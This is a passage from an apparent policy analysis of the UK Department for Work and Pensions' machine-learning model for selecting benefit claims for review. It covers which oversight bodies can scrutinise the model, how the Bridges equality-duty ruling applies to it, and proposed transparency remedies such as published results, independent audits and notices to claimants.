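A central list could give each model's name, department, purpose and stage of development without revealing anything sensitive. The few tools whose existence is secret could go in a confidential section. With such a list, Parliament would not have had to wait for a letter from the permanent secretary to learn that a model for selecting claims was approaching a live test.

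### What outside bodies can see and compel

Several bodies can question the department about the selection model, and some have strong legal powers.

| Body | What it can see | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Public Accounts Committee | Evidence from the department, in public or in private | It can call for witnesses and papers, but cannot order the department to change a model |
| National Audit Office | Any document it reasonably needs for its audits | Access and explanations, but no changes |
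| ICO | How an organisation uses personal data, and what it withholds from requesters | Disclosure, or changes to the use of personal data, including a halt |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Evidence it requires for a formal investigation or assessment | Compliance with equality law, through a court if necessary |
| Courts | Evidence from the parties to a case | They can rule that a practice is unlawful and quash decisions |

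The Public Accounts Committee has been the most productive of these so far. It received Healey's letter about the trial and the figures on how little the Advances model had saved. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, told Trendall that departments need to be "upfront and transparent" about machine learning to secure public confidence. But the committee depends heavily on the answers it gets. After it criticised the department's use of machine learning in January 2025, the department insisted there was nothing to worry about, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*.

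The committee also cannot control how quickly departments act on its recommendations. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) summarises a letter from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology about the committee's recommendations on AI in government. The department promised to carry out all of them but moved most of the deadlines from early 2026 to the autumn or later. None of the delayed recommendations concerned benefits, so this is evidence about the committee's influence in general.

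The National Audit Office has much greater access. Section 8 of the National Audit Act 1983 entitles its head to see the documents he reasonably requires and to demand explanations. The office could therefore examine the selection model's features, test plan and results without making the sensitive parts public. It could check whether the model is good value, but section 6 prevents it from questioning the merits of the underlying policy. It also audits all of central government, so it cannot follow every pilot.

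The ICO has the strongest powers over the model itself. Under the Data Protection Act 2018, it can demand information, inspect how an organisation handles personal data and order it to stop handling that data. Under freedom of information law, it can order a public body to release a document. If the body disobeys, the ICO can refer the matter to the High Court, which can treat the failure as contempt. Currie and Spring report that the commissioner warned the DWP in 2023 that it risked contempt for failing to release details of its modelling. They give the ICO much of the credit for the documents that came out.

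The Equality and Human Rights Commission enforces equality law in Britain. The Equality Act 2006 lets it investigate suspected discrimination, require evidence and assess whether a public body has met its equality duty. If an assessment finds a failure, the commission can issue a notice requiring the body to comply, and ask a court to enforce it. It could use these powers before any claimant knew enough to complain, which matters because people cannot see the model. An assessment takes considerable time and staff, so the commission has to choose its cases carefully.

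Courts usually become involved only when someone brings a case. A claimant seeking judicial review must normally act promptly and within three months, but may not know that a model played any part in the selection. Once a court gives permission for a case to proceed, the department must explain its decision candidly and disclose the relevant facts. A well-chosen case could therefore reveal more than years of information requests, but the court could refuse permission if the claimant has too little evidence at the start.

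This division of work leaves gaps. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) describes the law on AI as "patchy and confused" and notes that no single body coordinates its regulation. The auditors might look at the selection model's cost, the ICO at its use of data and the equality regulator at its effect on different groups, without any of them judging whether the trial as a whole was fair and worthwhile.

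### The equality duty and the Bridges case

The department has to consider equality even if nobody complains. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, known as the public sector equality duty, requires public bodies to have "due regard" to three aims in everything they do:

- eliminating discrimination, harassment and victimisation;
- advancing equality of opportunity between people who share a protected characteristic and people who do not;
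- fostering good relations between those groups.

The duty concerns how a body reaches its decisions. A department can meet it and still adopt a policy that disadvantages one group, as long as it has properly considered the effects and the policy is otherwise lawful. It can also breach the duty even if nobody has proved discrimination.

The Court of Appeal applied this duty to software in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). The police had trialled live facial recognition, which scanned the faces of people in public places and compared them with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, argued among other things that the force had not properly considered whether the software made more mistakes with women or people from ethnic minorities.

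The court agreed with him on that point. It ruled that the force had broken the law because it had never tried to check, either itself or through someone independent, whether the software was free of unacceptable bias. The court did not find that the software was biased. The supplier had refused to disclose details of its training data for commercial reasons, but the court held that the force still had to meet its duty, which it could not delegate.

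The force also pointed out that officers checked every match before acting on it. The court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software, and noted that people make mistakes too. It said police forces would want to satisfy themselves that they had done everything reasonable to make sure the software had no racial or gender bias.

The *Bridges* ruling weakens the department's argument that human decisions make up for the characteristics it has not analysed for bias. Having a person make the decision is a useful safeguard, but it is a weak reason for not looking for bias. Calling the exercise a trial would not help the department much either, because the police in *Bridges* were also running a trial.

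The cases differ in important ways. The department has tested the Advances model repeatedly and may have tested the selection model thoroughly before the trial. It has also given a sensible statistical reason for not publishing results on ethnicity. A court would probably ask whether the department could reasonably have collected better data, and how much effort the likely harm from a review justified.

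Under *Bridges*, a public body must investigate bias but need not publish its findings. A department could meet the equality duty with a careful internal analysis that no claimant saw. Outsiders would then have to trust the department's account of the result, request the analysis, or go to court.

### Possible remedies

Publishing aggregate results would be the easiest improvement. These would include the number of claims the selection model flagged, the number staff chose, the hit rates for the model and for random selection, and fairness results for each group large enough to measure. Ben Spencer asked for figures of this kind in October 2026, according to UK Parliament. The department needs most of them to judge the trial, so releasing them would take little extra work.

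Publishing early figures from a small test could mislead people or influence the agents still taking part. The department could avoid both problems by announcing now what it will publish and releasing the results when the test ends. It would also have to merge very small groups to protect people's privacy.

An independent auditor with confidential access to the parts that should stay secret, including the features and weights, could look for proxies, rerun the fairness tests and check whether the sampling was sound. The Independent Monitoring Authority's inquiry showed that the department can let outsiders see classified material, but also that the public may get a conclusion without the figures needed to check it. An audit would be more convincing if the auditor chose the tests and published the method and aggregate results.

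Selman told Trendall that claimants should also be notified if an automated tool plays a part in a decision about them, because they need the information to exercise their rights. The notice could say that a model helped staff choose the claim for review and that this is not an accusation, and explain how to complain.

Such notices might help organised fraudsters, who could compare many claims to work out what the model looks for. The added risk is limited because the journal message already shows them which of their claims are under review. They would learn from the notice only that a model was involved, though that would help them to ignore the claims picked at random. Sending the notice after the review would reduce the risk further. A notice might also frighten people who would otherwise have assumed that the check was routine, so the department should test the wording with claimants.

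Big Brother Watch wants the department to pause any model with unexplained disparities, Computer Weekly reports. For the selection model, this would presumably mean going back to simple rules and random selection. A pause would be fairer only if the rules were less biased than the model. Currie and Spring found that the department had released no fairness analysis of its data matching in the seven years they studied, and it does not appear to have published one for the rules that select claims for review. The department should publish the same fairness comparisons for the rules as it publishes for the model.

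Parliament could also make compliance with the ATRS a legal duty, with a deadline and a right to challenge redactions. The usual objection is that departments would spend time on paperwork and write vague records to avoid legal trouble, and the Advances record suggests this could happen. Departments might also fail to comply. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the US Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency failed to meet even the minimal standards for disclosing their use of AI.

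A legal duty would therefore need an enforcer who could spot missing records and demand them. The ICO would be the obvious choice because it already rules on the exemptions that the ATRS adopts, but it would need more staff to avoid adding to the delays. Ministers could make a smaller change without legislation by requiring departments to publish the record before using a model on live claims. Under that rule, the public would have had the basic facts about the selection model before the first claimant received a journal message.
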